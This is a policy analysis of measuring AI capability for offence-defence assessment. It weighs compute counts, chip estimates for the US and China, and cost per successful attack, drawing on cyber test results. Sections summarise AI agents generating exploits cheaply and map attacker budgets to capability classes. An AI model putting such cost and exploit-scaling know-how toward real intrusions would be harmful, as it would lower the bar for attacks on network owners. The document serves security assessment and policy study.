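# Measuring AI capability for offence-defence assessment: total resources or conversion efficiency

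## Resources, conversion and the offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance, a concept from international relations, describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Political scientists developed it to explain why war is more likely in some periods than in others. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have adopted it because many AI tools help both attackers and defenders. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or an intruder exploit them.

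In practice, an analyst usually has to judge whether a particular actor A, with the help of AI, could break into actor B's computer networks or overrun B's forces. The analyst has a count of the AI chips that A owns or can rent, and the average price A would pay for an AI model to complete one task of a certain kind, such as finding a flaw in a given program. The chip count describes part of A's total resources, which are the chips, money, staff and energy that A holds or can buy. The price describes A's conversion efficiency, or how much attack or defence capability A gets from a unit of those resources. Analysts disagree about which measure is more informative, and some hold that neither is much use until one knows who B is and what A is trying to achieve.

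### A ratio of costs

Critics of offence-defence theory made two complaints about its central term: it had no agreed definition, and nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, replied to both by defining the balance as one cost divided by another:

balance = cost of the forces the attacker requires to take territory ÷ cost of the forces the defender has deployed

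If a defender has spent $1 billion on its forces and an attacker would have to spend $3 billion to defeat them, the balance is 3. A higher ratio is better for the defender. The ratio is defined for a stated objective and a particular opponent, so the same attacker can face a balance of 3 against one neighbour and 1.2 against another.

Other writers use the term more broadly. Van Evera, a political scientist who published a rival account in the same year, defined the balance as the relative ease of aggression and of defence against aggression, and counted diplomatic as well as military factors among its causes. By his definition, a new alliance could shift the balance even if every weapon cost the same as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes the balance as "the relative advantage between attackers and defenders". This definition is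 easy to apply, but the balance it describes is hard to measure because it has no unit. Some work on AI and cyber security keeps the older sense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), for example, defines the balance by the comparative investment that each side needs for victory, and credits Glaser and Kaufmann with an early formalisation. The cost ratio is the most useful of these definitions for AI, because task prices are already costs and chip counts can be converted into them.

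### Power, balance and skill

Glaser and Kaufmann distinguish the offence-defence balance from power, which they define as one state's resources relative to another's. In their account, the balance expresses a state's ability to convert power into military capability, so dividing power by the balance indicates the attacker's prospects. The attacker has more resources than it needs if the result is above 1, and too few if it is below 1.

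Skill, an actor's ability to use its means well, is a third variable. Glaser and Kaufmann can treat it separately because they calculate the balance as if states chose their forces and strategies optimally. A badly led army may therefore lose even when the quotient favours attack. For AI, skill would include how well an actor's staff build the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions.

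In an invented example, an attacker has 10 units of resources and a defender has 4, all of which the defender spends on defence. Power is the ratio of their resources, 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. The offence-defence balance is 3, so the attacker needs 3 × 4 = 12 units to succeed, two more than it has.

| Case | Attacker's resources | Defender's resources | Power | Balance | Power ÷ balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
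| Starting position | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Attacker's required cost halves | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Attacker's resources double | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |

The attack fails in the first row and succeeds by the same margin in the other two. An analyst who tracked only the attacker's chips would miss the change in the second row, and one who tracked only its costs would miss the change in the third. Either measure can still express the attacker's overall progress, because doubling its chips has exactly the same effect as halving its costs.

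This equivalence depends on conversion being proportional, meaning that each unit of capability takes the same amount of resources, however many units the actor acquires and whoever the actor is. Some improvements fit this assumption. If the price of running a model halves, the same budget buys twice as much use of the model, just as a doubled budget would have at the old price. A more capable model may not fit it. If an attack includes a step that the attacker's present model never completes, the attacker fails with 20 units of resources and also with 200, while a better model might complete the step with a fraction of a unit.

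Some evidence suggests that real tasks resemble this second case. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) argues that today's agents, AI models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, generally either do a task more cheaply than a person or cannot do it at all. If he is right, spending on agents achieves a great deal at first, but further spending achieves little or nothing more.

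Proportionality can also fail on the defender's side. The balance may be 3 when the defender spends 4 but different when the defender spends 40. To allow for this, some theorists replace the single ratio with a contest success function, a formula that gives the expected outcome of an attack from what each side invests.

### Compute, tokens and budgets

The chips on the analyst's first page provide compute, or computing capacity for AI. People measure compute as the number of chips, the operations those chips can perform each second, or the total operations they perform over some period. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one step of arithmetic on decimal numbers.

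Training compute is the compute a developer uses to produce a model by adjusting its parameters (its internal numerical settings) over a very large body of data. Test-time compute is what the finished model uses while it works on a particular task. Training compute limits which models A can create for itself, but A may be able to rent somebody else's model or download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. Test-time compute limits how much work A can get out of whichever model it has.

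Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Test-time compute is usually measured in tokens because providers charge by the token. Testers normally set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt. These budgets vary widely. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, limited models to 2.5 million tokens in one set of cyber tests but allowed up to 100 million on its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack or defence. It kept the lower limit in the first set because, without it, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they could finish.

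A success rate means little without the compute budget behind it. AISI notes that most evaluations of agents still reduce capability to a single number, which does not show how much compute the agent was allowed to use. In AISI's cyber tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens per attempt, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Success therefore kept rising with the budget, but less than proportionally. If each doubling adds 10 points, an attacker with a 20 per cent chance of success needs four times the tokens to reach 40 per cent.

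### Cost per success

The price on the analyst's second page combines the cost of an attempt with the chance that it works. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, give the standard formula:

cost per success = expected cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt succeeds

The average cost of an attempt is the average number of tokens it uses multiplied by the price per token, plus any other charges, such as fees for outside services. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, an actor needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once, so the expected cost per success is the average cost of an attempt divided by *p*. When *p* is zero, the cost per success is infinite.

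Suppose a model uses 2 million tokens per attempt, at $5 per million, and succeeds one time in four. Each attempt costs $10, so a success costs $40 on average. A smaller model costs $2 per attempt but succeeds one time in fifty, so a success costs $100 on average. The smaller model therefore costs two and a half times as much per success, even though each attempt costs a fifth as much.

Failures usually account for most of the bill. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) separates the two kinds of attempt in a formula for energy that works equally well for money:

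cost per success = cost of a successful attempt + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × cost of a failed attempt

Under a token budget, most failed attempts use up the whole budget, so they tend to cost at least as much as successful ones. If a success in the example above costs $4 and a failure costs $12, the average is still $10 an attempt. The $40 then consists of $4 for the successful attempt and $36 for an average of three failures.

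The formula applies to a single task and does not describe the average over many tasks of unequal difficulty. *The Retry Tax* (2026) considers a set in which half the tasks have a 90 per cent chance of success and half have a 10 per cent chance. After one attempt at every task, nine in ten of those remaining are hard, and each further round of attempts completes fewer tasks per dollar. In one of the paper's comparisons, raising the limit from one attempt to four completed more tasks but increased the average cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. An attacker who can choose the easiest of many targets pays something close to the lower figure, but that choice is not available to one who must get into a particular network.

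### From chips to outcomes

Chips produce tokens, tokens are used to attempt tasks, and completed tasks contribute to an outcome such as a stolen file or a lost position. Analysts compare power by the resources at the start of this process. The offence-defence balance concerns the outcome, because it is defined in terms of success at an objective. Conversion efficiency describes how well resources are turned into outcomes, and cost per success measures part of that conversion, from money or tokens to completed tasks.

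Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, worked through most of the chain for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in October 2025. The numbers describe GPT-5, a model that newer ones have since overtaken, and Epoch called the calculation speculative, but the method is clear:

1. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, and used about 480,000 of them to run models rather than to train them or to experiment.
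2. Assuming that the chips did between 5 and 30 per cent of the work they were theoretically capable of, that came to about 10²⁵ operations a day.
3. GPT-5 probably needed between 100 billion and 600 billion operations for each token, which implies roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, from the number of messages that ChatGPT users send, gave about 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two into a median of 19 trillion.
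4. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, a task cost between $1 and $10, against $50 to $100 for an engineer's hour.

Dividing the daily tokens by the tokens per task gives between 19 million and 190 million one-hour tasks a day. Epoch converted its own result into "digital workers" and got a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom. An analyst who estimates capability from a chip count takes on uncertainty of this size before considering any opponent.

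Outsiders seldom see a company's chips. *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how Epoch AI infers OpenAI's holdings from the electrical capacity of its data centres and the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year. Knowing who owns the chips also does not show how they are used. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI concluded that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a national total may be a poor measure of how much compute an attacker could direct at one target.

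The number of tokens a chip can produce depends heavily on the task. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated what 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. They could write about 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but about 500 million, a fortieth as many, with requests of 128,000 tokens. Long requests use up both arithmetic and memory capacity because the model has to process the whole request before it writes anything, then read back a stored record of the text so far for each new token. Agents that work through large programs or long logs make long requests, so cyber operations are likely to get far fewer tokens from a chip than ordinary conversation does.

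Testers can directly measure the next link, from tokens to completed tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) did so for attack and defence in a common harness, with dollars as the shared unit. The attack test was Cybench, a set of security puzzles that require the solver to recover a hidden string of text. The defence test was 31 questions about intrusions, to be answered from security logs. On the attack puzzles, DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, solved 76.1 per cent with a spending limit of $0.80 an attempt and 86.4 per cent with a limit of $2.10. On the defence questions, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent. These figures make it unsafe to assume that both sides convert spending into completed tasks at one fixed rate. They do not establish that money helps attackers more than defenders in general,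 because the two tests differ in difficulty and scoring.

Completing a task once may not give an actor the outcome it needs. An intruder who can keep trying may need only one success, while a defender may need a method that works every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran eighteen models twenty times on each of 507 office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at about 13 cents. When models were ranked instead by total cost divided by the number of tasks completed in all twenty trials, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to third and GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second. These were business workflows rather than security tasks, but rankings could change in the same way wherever one side can tolerate failures and the other cannot.

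The definition of success can also decide which side appears to be ahead. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in contests where each team attacks the other's systems and protects its own. Defending agents patched a flaw in 54.3 per cent of cases and attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3 per cent, a statistically significant lead for defence. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9 per cent when the patched service also had to stay available to its users, and to 15.2 per cent when they had to keep out every intrusion. Under either stricter rule, the difference between attack and defence was no longer significant.

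## The case for counting total compute

An intruder who needs only one success can make up for a low success rate by making more attempts. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how attackers might steal the parameters of AI models, rated the chance that a single operation of a given kind would succeed. Its authors added that the chance of at least one success is higher when many such operations take place. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

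1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt, an attacker who tries once will probably fail, but one who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of getting in at least once if the attempts are independent. Attempts on a single network seldom are, because a defender who notices the first can prepare for the second. Extra attempts therefore help most when the attacker can spread them over many targets.

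Analysts who count total compute argue that if rivals have models of about the same quality, the side that can run more copies has the advantage, and the number of copies depends on chips.

### How many AI workers a country can run

Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute and AI policy, applied this reasoning to the United States and China in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year and thought policymakers would worry about this too much. He compared compute to factory equipment. A firm with one production line can make the same flagship product as a firm with ten, but it makes fewer units, pays more for each because it spreads its fixed costs over fewer sales, and has no spare line for trying something new. Similarly, a country with few chips can still train an excellent model, since even American companies spend only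 a fraction of their compute on training their best ones. But it cannot run that model as widely or support as many competing laboratories as a country with many chips.

Heim then asked readers to think of AI systems as remote employees. The number that a country can employ at once is:

number of AI workers = compute available for running models ÷ compute that each worker uses

If both countries' models need the same compute per worker, a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI workers. If the model in the country with less compute needs only half as much per worker, the lead shrinks to five to one. Heim's conclusion therefore assumes that conversion efficiency is similar on both sides.

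Because training a leading model takes a fixed amount of compute, a country's lead in the number of AI workers it can run can be larger than its lead in chips. Suppose one country has 100 units of compute, its rival has 10, and training a leading model takes 5. After each trains one, the first has 95 units left to run it and the second has 5, so a 10 to 1 lead in chips becomes a 19 to 1 lead in AI workers. The country with more compute may also gain from reaching a new capability first, as large investors in compute often do.

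Heim gives two different figures for the American lead. His chart gives the United States 77 per cent of compute and China 12 per cent, a ratio of about 6.4, while his text gives the United States "roughly 10 times" as much as China. He does not explain the difference. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) attributes to RAND an estimate that the American lead could be as much as tenfold in high-performance clusters, large groups of chips that work together, so Heim's two figures may measure different things. Under the formula above, using 10 instead of 6.4 raises the American lead in AI workers by more than half.

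Heim wrote about economic growth, using drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research as examples. His argument also applies to security, because the same AI workers could search software for flaws or repair them. It does not establish whether offence or defence gains, since a country with more AI workers could use them for either purpose. Much of the country's compute also belongs to private companies, and its government has only limited access to it.

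### One laboratory or a whole country

Barath Harithas, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), agreed that compute was the right thing to measure but doubted that much could be concluded from a national total. His CSIS paper *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by February 2025 (cited in Harithas 2025), projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators, the chips that do most AI work, about three times China's 4.6 million. One of the paper's headings gives China 4.8 million, but the figures beneath it add up to 4.59 million.

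Harithas argued that China could fall short of the American total as long as it brought together enough chips for at least one of its laboratories to keep up. The largest American training cluster at the time, xAI's in Memphis, had about 100,000 chips. He thought China could match it and probably keep pace as clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. He compared this with nuclear deterrence, where a country can deter a rival that has more weapons.

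His argument holds only for a limited time, which brings him closer to Heim. If training one leading model takes millions of chips by 2030, as he thought likely on current trends, a country would need a very large total stock just to equip one laboratory. Concentrating its chips helps the smaller country only while the largest training run needs a small share of them.

More recent evidence suggests that this limit may already be near. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, published in May 2026, cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. If that is right, China could match OpenAI only by pooling every Chinese AI company's chips and giving up all their other uses. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, scientists from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups put the chance that a Chinese company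 would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, mainly because of the compute gap.

The choice between Heim's measure and Harithas's depends on where an attacker gets its model. If the attacker has to train its own, Harithas's question about concentration is the relevant one. If it can rent or download a suitable model, the number of copies matters more, so Heim's measure is the better choice.

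### Tokens as the limit in cyber operations

Drew Breunig made a similar case for cyber security in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026). He began from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos kept making progress as the institute raised the model's token budget to 100 million. He concluded that to secure a system, its defender must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. The title refers to the method by which some cryptocurrencies reward whoever does the most computation. Breunig thought security was becoming a similar contest, decided by money rather than cleverness.

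The rule applies only if using more tokens keeps finding more flaws. Breunig stated this condition himself, and the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo has disputed it. If the condition holds, cheaper tokens do not help the defender, because attackers can buy them at the same price. Breunig argued that the amount a defender must spend depends instead on the market value of an exploit, a program or method that takes advantage of a flaw. If a working exploit is worth $100,000, attackers have a reason to spend up to about that much to find one, and the defender has to outspend them whatever a token costs.

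Total resources matter most when a defender has many systems to protect. Suppose an attacker has $1 million and can choose among 1,000 companies, each with its own software. Any of them might face the whole $1 million, so under Breunig's rule each would have to spend more than that, for a total of over $1 billion. If all 1,000 used the same software, they could protect it together for a little over $1 million. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, a note on Breunig's article, pointed out that open-source code has this advantage, because the tokens one user spends on securing it benefit all the others. Breunig cautioned that a flaw in widely used code is worth more to attackers, so they will spend more on looking for it.

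In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan advised readers to assume that the number of tokens a state or group can process over time, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit its ability to develop exploits and break into networks. His evidence was a January 2026 experiment in which he gave agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in a small program that runs JavaScript code. The agents had to produce working exploits in six scenarios with different protections.

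The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. A run of 30 million tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5, which was enough for all but the hardest task. That task took GPT-5.2 about 50 million tokens, three hours and $50, though Heelan put the true cost nearer $150 because he had four agents working on it in parallel. As the tasks got harder, using more tokens kept producing solutions, and Heelan reached the limit of his budget before he reached the limit of the models' ability. But the program was at least ten times smaller and simpler than its equivalents in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and Heelan acknowledged that nobody would know whether the result extended to those without using the tokens to test it.

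Heelan set two conditions for a task to depend on tokens in this way. An agent must be able to search for solutions, and to check them quickly and accurately, without human help. Exploit writing meets both conditions because the attacker can build a copy of the target and see at once whether an exploit works.

Much of an intrusion, unlike exploit development, takes place inside a live network, where an agent cannot try everything because one wrong action may alert the defender and end the operation. Heelan said his experiment provided less information about these tasks, which include moving through a network, staying in it and removing data. He suggested watching whether companies begin to sell agents that fully automate the work of engineers who keep large computer systems running. A single mistake in that job can also do serious damage, so if such agents are sold, similar ones could probably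 carry out more of an intrusion. Until then, his evidence supports counting tokens for exploit development but is much weaker for the rest of an attack.

### What an attacker's budget buys

Security planners already sort attackers by their resources. In 2024, RAND set out five classes of cyber operation in consultation with experts, and described each by the people, time and money that a comparable operation would need.

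| Class | Comparable staff and time | Budget | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; insiders with less money but better access |
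| 4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The highest priorities of the most capable states |

RAND's scale simplifies a good deal by combining money, skill, staff, access and infrastructure into one ranking, in which each class has all the abilities of those below it. Experts rated what each class could do with the methods of 2024, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some of these methods might change substantially. The classes remain in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions with the same budgets and staff numbers.

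The prices in the previous section show how much AI may already have changed what these budgets buy. An attacker in the lowest class could pay for about 33 runs like Heelan's at $30 each. Breunig priced each of the 100-million-token attempts in the British test at $12,500. At that price, an attacker in the second class could not afford a single attempt, while one in the third could buy 80 and one in the fourth 800. Breunig's price works out to $125 per million tokens, compared with Heelan's $1. Mythos was a more expensive model, and Breunig may also have priced the text it read at the higher rate that providers charge for text a model writes. An analyst who used the wrong price could place an attacker in the wrong class.

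The classes still make sense as levels of capability. RAND defined each by comparison with a team of a certain size, so a lone attacker whose agents do the work of ten professionals belongs in the third class, even if the operation cost $5,000. But an attacker's class can no longer be inferred from their budget. A company that prepares for the second class because it expects only attackers with $10,000 may face operations of the third class. These operations may also become much more common, since far more people can raise $10,000 than $1 million.

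Tokens cannot provide everything that attackers in the higher classes have. The fourth and fifth classes have infrastructure built up over years, legal protection from a state and the ability to intercept communications. RAND also pointed out that a state that has already developed its tools can carry out one more attack for much less than the tools cost to build, so a budget for one operation understates what such a state can do. Other attacks need little money, whoever carries them out. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several methods as feasible even for the weakest class, including the use of exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these methods depend on the defender's mistakes. The experts were most concerned about people who reveal secrets, deliberately or in casual conversation. More compute would add little to such attacks.

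### Chips of unequal performance

If total compute is to decide such comparisons, somebody has to count it. A simple count of chips is misleading because a new Nvidia chip may do many times the work of an old or deliberately weakened one. Feith, in testimony to the US Congress in June 2026, put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. Most researchers therefore convert each chip into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the method:

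H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of each chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations (calculations on low-precision numbers) per second as an H100.

Harithas's totals did not weight chips in this way, and he noted that American chips were more powerful on average. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a detailed 2026 estimate by Aqib Zakaria, shows how much the weighting matters. Zakaria estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American controls on chip exports to China. Those H20s amount to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents.

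Zakaria's estimates also allow a check on Harithas's projections. Harithas expected China to have 4.59 million chips from three sources, and for each of them Zakaria's later figure is lower:

- 790,000 A800s and H800s, earlier Nvidia chips for the Chinese market, against about 237,500.
- 1.9 million H20s and a planned successor, against about 1.5 million H20s.
- 1.9 million Huawei chips, against 1.25 million.

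Together they come to about 3 million, roughly a third below the projection. Zakaria also counted several smaller Chinese chipmakers that Harithas left out, but even with them the total is still below 4.6 million.

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic but leave out memory, networking and software. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 has unusually fast memory and may be better than an H100 at running a finished model, although it counts as only 15 per cent of one. A country that wanted to run many copies of an open-weight model could therefore do more with its H20s than their H100-equivalent count implies. For training, the count may instead overstate what chips can do. Heim estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and that the Huawei cluster would use more energy and be harder to coordinate.

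Comparisons that use government figures can also mix number formats. Harithas compared a Chinese target of 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion operations a second, with about 8,840 exaflops at the leading American laboratories, a ratio of nearly 30. For the American total, he counted each H100 as 4 petaflops (4 million billion operations a second), which is Nvidia's quoted peak for 8-bit numbers with a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers and no shortcut, an H100 reaches about 1 petaflop. Harithas did not say which number format the Chinese target used, but if it was 16-bit without the shortcut, the ratio on the same basis would be about 7.

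The official Chinese count that Tao cites, 788 exaflops in June 2025, uses 16-bit numbers. That is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s at 1 petaflop each. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to an official speech that put the total at 1,590 exaflops by the end of 2025. If that figure also uses 16-bit numbers, it is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. These are the newest public estimates of ownership and replace the 2025 counts by Heim and Harithas. On their face, they support Heim's view that the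 American lead is very large.

The 5 per cent figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) later cited indictments and press investigations that pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it gave a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

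Renting is legal and may be more important. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an agreement that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider for $1.2 billion. It also found that at least eleven entities linked to the Chinese state had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Zakaria's median for all such remote access is about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million, and he called this the most uncertain part of his estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) starts from the supply of chips and estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for anyone to rent.

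China's share therefore depends on what the analyst includes. The percentages in the second and third rows are the estimates divided by Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

| What the count includes | China's share, end of 2025 | Lead of the five American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made in China | Just over 5% | About 14 to 1 |
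| The same, plus smuggled chips | About 9% | About 8 to 1 |
| The same, plus rented chips abroad | About 14% | About 5 to 1 |

Both of Heim's ratios, 6.4 and 10, lie between the extremes. The third row also counts some chips twice, since a chip that Tencent rents from an American company appears in both the American and Chinese totals. An analyst who wants to know what an attacker can run should assign such a chip to the user's country rather than the owner's.

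Here too, the Chinese share depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same Epoch AI database but measures the electrical power that chips draw, which gives a Chinese share of about 11 per cent. Chinese chips probably do less work per watt, so their share of power would be larger than their share of operations. Some of the difference may also come from smuggled chips, which the database has included since 30 April 2026 (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026).

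Zakaria estimated China's total compute, including rented chips, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. His colleague Nick Corvino, in a companion article for ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also got about 2.8 million. The two did not share their numbers until they had finished. But Corvino admitted that his method involved much guesswork and that both estimates might be wrong by offsetting amounts. Zakaria's estimate for chips inside China, about 1.8 million, also agrees with Epoch AI's, but that is weaker support because he took many of his inputs from Epoch AI.

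### Concealment and correction

Some owners have reasons to hide their chips. Harithas expected China to conceal both weaknesses and strengths. It could, for example, place large clusters at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where their demand for power would not stand out. He thought the United States might learn of major Chinese advances only a year or two after they happened, and that China might publicise unimpressive targets to draw attention away from better ones. If he was right, such concealment may have distorted his own count too.

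Estimates of chip smuggling can change after a single piece of news. Zakaria raised his median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after it emerged that executives at Supermicro, a server manufacturer, had allegedly planned to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. CNAS (2025), a report from a Washington research institute, gave a wide range for 2024, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips. A gap in trade statistics is another sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

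Compute is also hard to attribute to its legal owners. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but researchers must use analysts' estimates to divide that half among those customers. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the world total. The error was 5 per cent of the total, about as much as the estimated compute that Chinese companies legally owned.

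These uncertainties are too small to change which of the two countries has more compute. Even if China had 4.8 million H100-equivalents, the top of Zakaria's range, Google alone would have slightly more. But the uncertainties do matter to an analyst deciding whether the lead is 5 to 1 or 14 to 1.

### Chips that are idle or already in use

A chip may be owned but unavailable for attack or defence. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimated that only about 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes about three months to go from sale to use. Smuggled chips may stay idle longer when they break, because Nvidia does not service them. Zakaria did not subtract chips that had worn out.

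Most working chips are already in use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of those in operation. Epoch AI lists other uses at the largest owners, such as choosing which advertisements and posts people see, improving search results and renting capacity to customers. Some of these uses are lucrative, and rented capacity is often under contract. Carnegie Endowment reports that much of the capacity in Southeast Asian data centres will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. An owner could move chips to security work in an emergency, but would have to give up revenue or break agreements.

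A chip total also does not show how developers divide compute between training models and running them. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, but only about 6 per cent of its compute for running models. Smuggled chips therefore mattered more to China's ability to create models than to its ability to use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, for training and for running models. An analyst who follows Heim would compare the compute used for running models, since it determines the number of AI workers.

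A single attack would need very little of any country's total compute. Epoch AI's estimate for the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on long requests works out at about 147 tokens a second per chip. At that rate, 1,000 recent Nvidia chips could generate 100 million tokens, the largest budget in AISI's tests, about 127 times a day. A compute shortage would affect defenders sooner. If 10,000 organisations each used 100 million tokens a day to test their own networks, together they would need nearly 80,000 of these chips.

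## The case for measuring the cost of success

A single attack can need very little compute, so analysts who prefer to measure the cost of success think it is wrong to start with a national total. They ask what it costs to achieve one objective, and then which actors can pay that cost.

### One objective and its price

An attacker that wants a particular file needs only enough capability to steal that file, and it becomes dangerous to the file's owner when the cost of succeeding falls below its budget. Suppose a criminal group has $20,000. If stealing the file costs $1 million on average, the owner can probably ignore the group. If the cost falls to $10,000, the group can afford the theft, even though its share of world compute is still negligible.

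In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) based a method of testing AI models on this idea. They argued that the main risk of advanced AI in cyber security is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to take a lot of time, money or expertise. Finding a previously unknown flaw can take an expert months, for example, and such costs have largely limited complex attacks to well-funded actors. To track the change, they proposed choosing a "basket" of typical attacks from real incidents and re-estimating its cost as models improve, much as statisticians measure inflation by repricing a basket of goods.

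### What a stock of chips can do

At the speeds Epoch AI estimated for long requests, 1,000 recent Nvidia chips could make about 127 attempts a day at 100 million tokens each. That would yield about 13 successes a day if one attempt in ten succeeds, but only one every eight days if one in 1,000 does. The chip count is the same in both cases, so an analyst needs the success rate to tell them apart.

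Heim's comparison of the United States and China includes a conversion rate, the compute each AI worker uses, but he assumed it was about the same in both countries. People who favour cost per success want to measure this rate for each model and task, because it varies widely. With the same limit of $2.10 an attempt, Kassianik and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 per cent of their attack puzzles at $1.16 per solution, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2 per cent at $3.18. An actor using Opus 4.8 would have got little more than a third as many solutions for the same money.

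In the same test, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts. Kassianik and colleagues attributed this to its safety filters and drew no conclusion about its ability. An actor with access to an unrestricted version might therefore solve the puzzles cheaply, even though ordinary customers could not get a solution from the model at any price.

### How many actors can pay

A fall in the average cost of a successful attack can also increase the number of actors capable of one, which national totals don't measure. In the following invented example, 1,000 actors are interested in the same kind of attack, and an actor counts as capable if it can pay the average cost of one success.

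| Number of actors | Budget of each | Successes each can afford at $1 million | Successes each can afford at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50 million | 50 | 5,000 |
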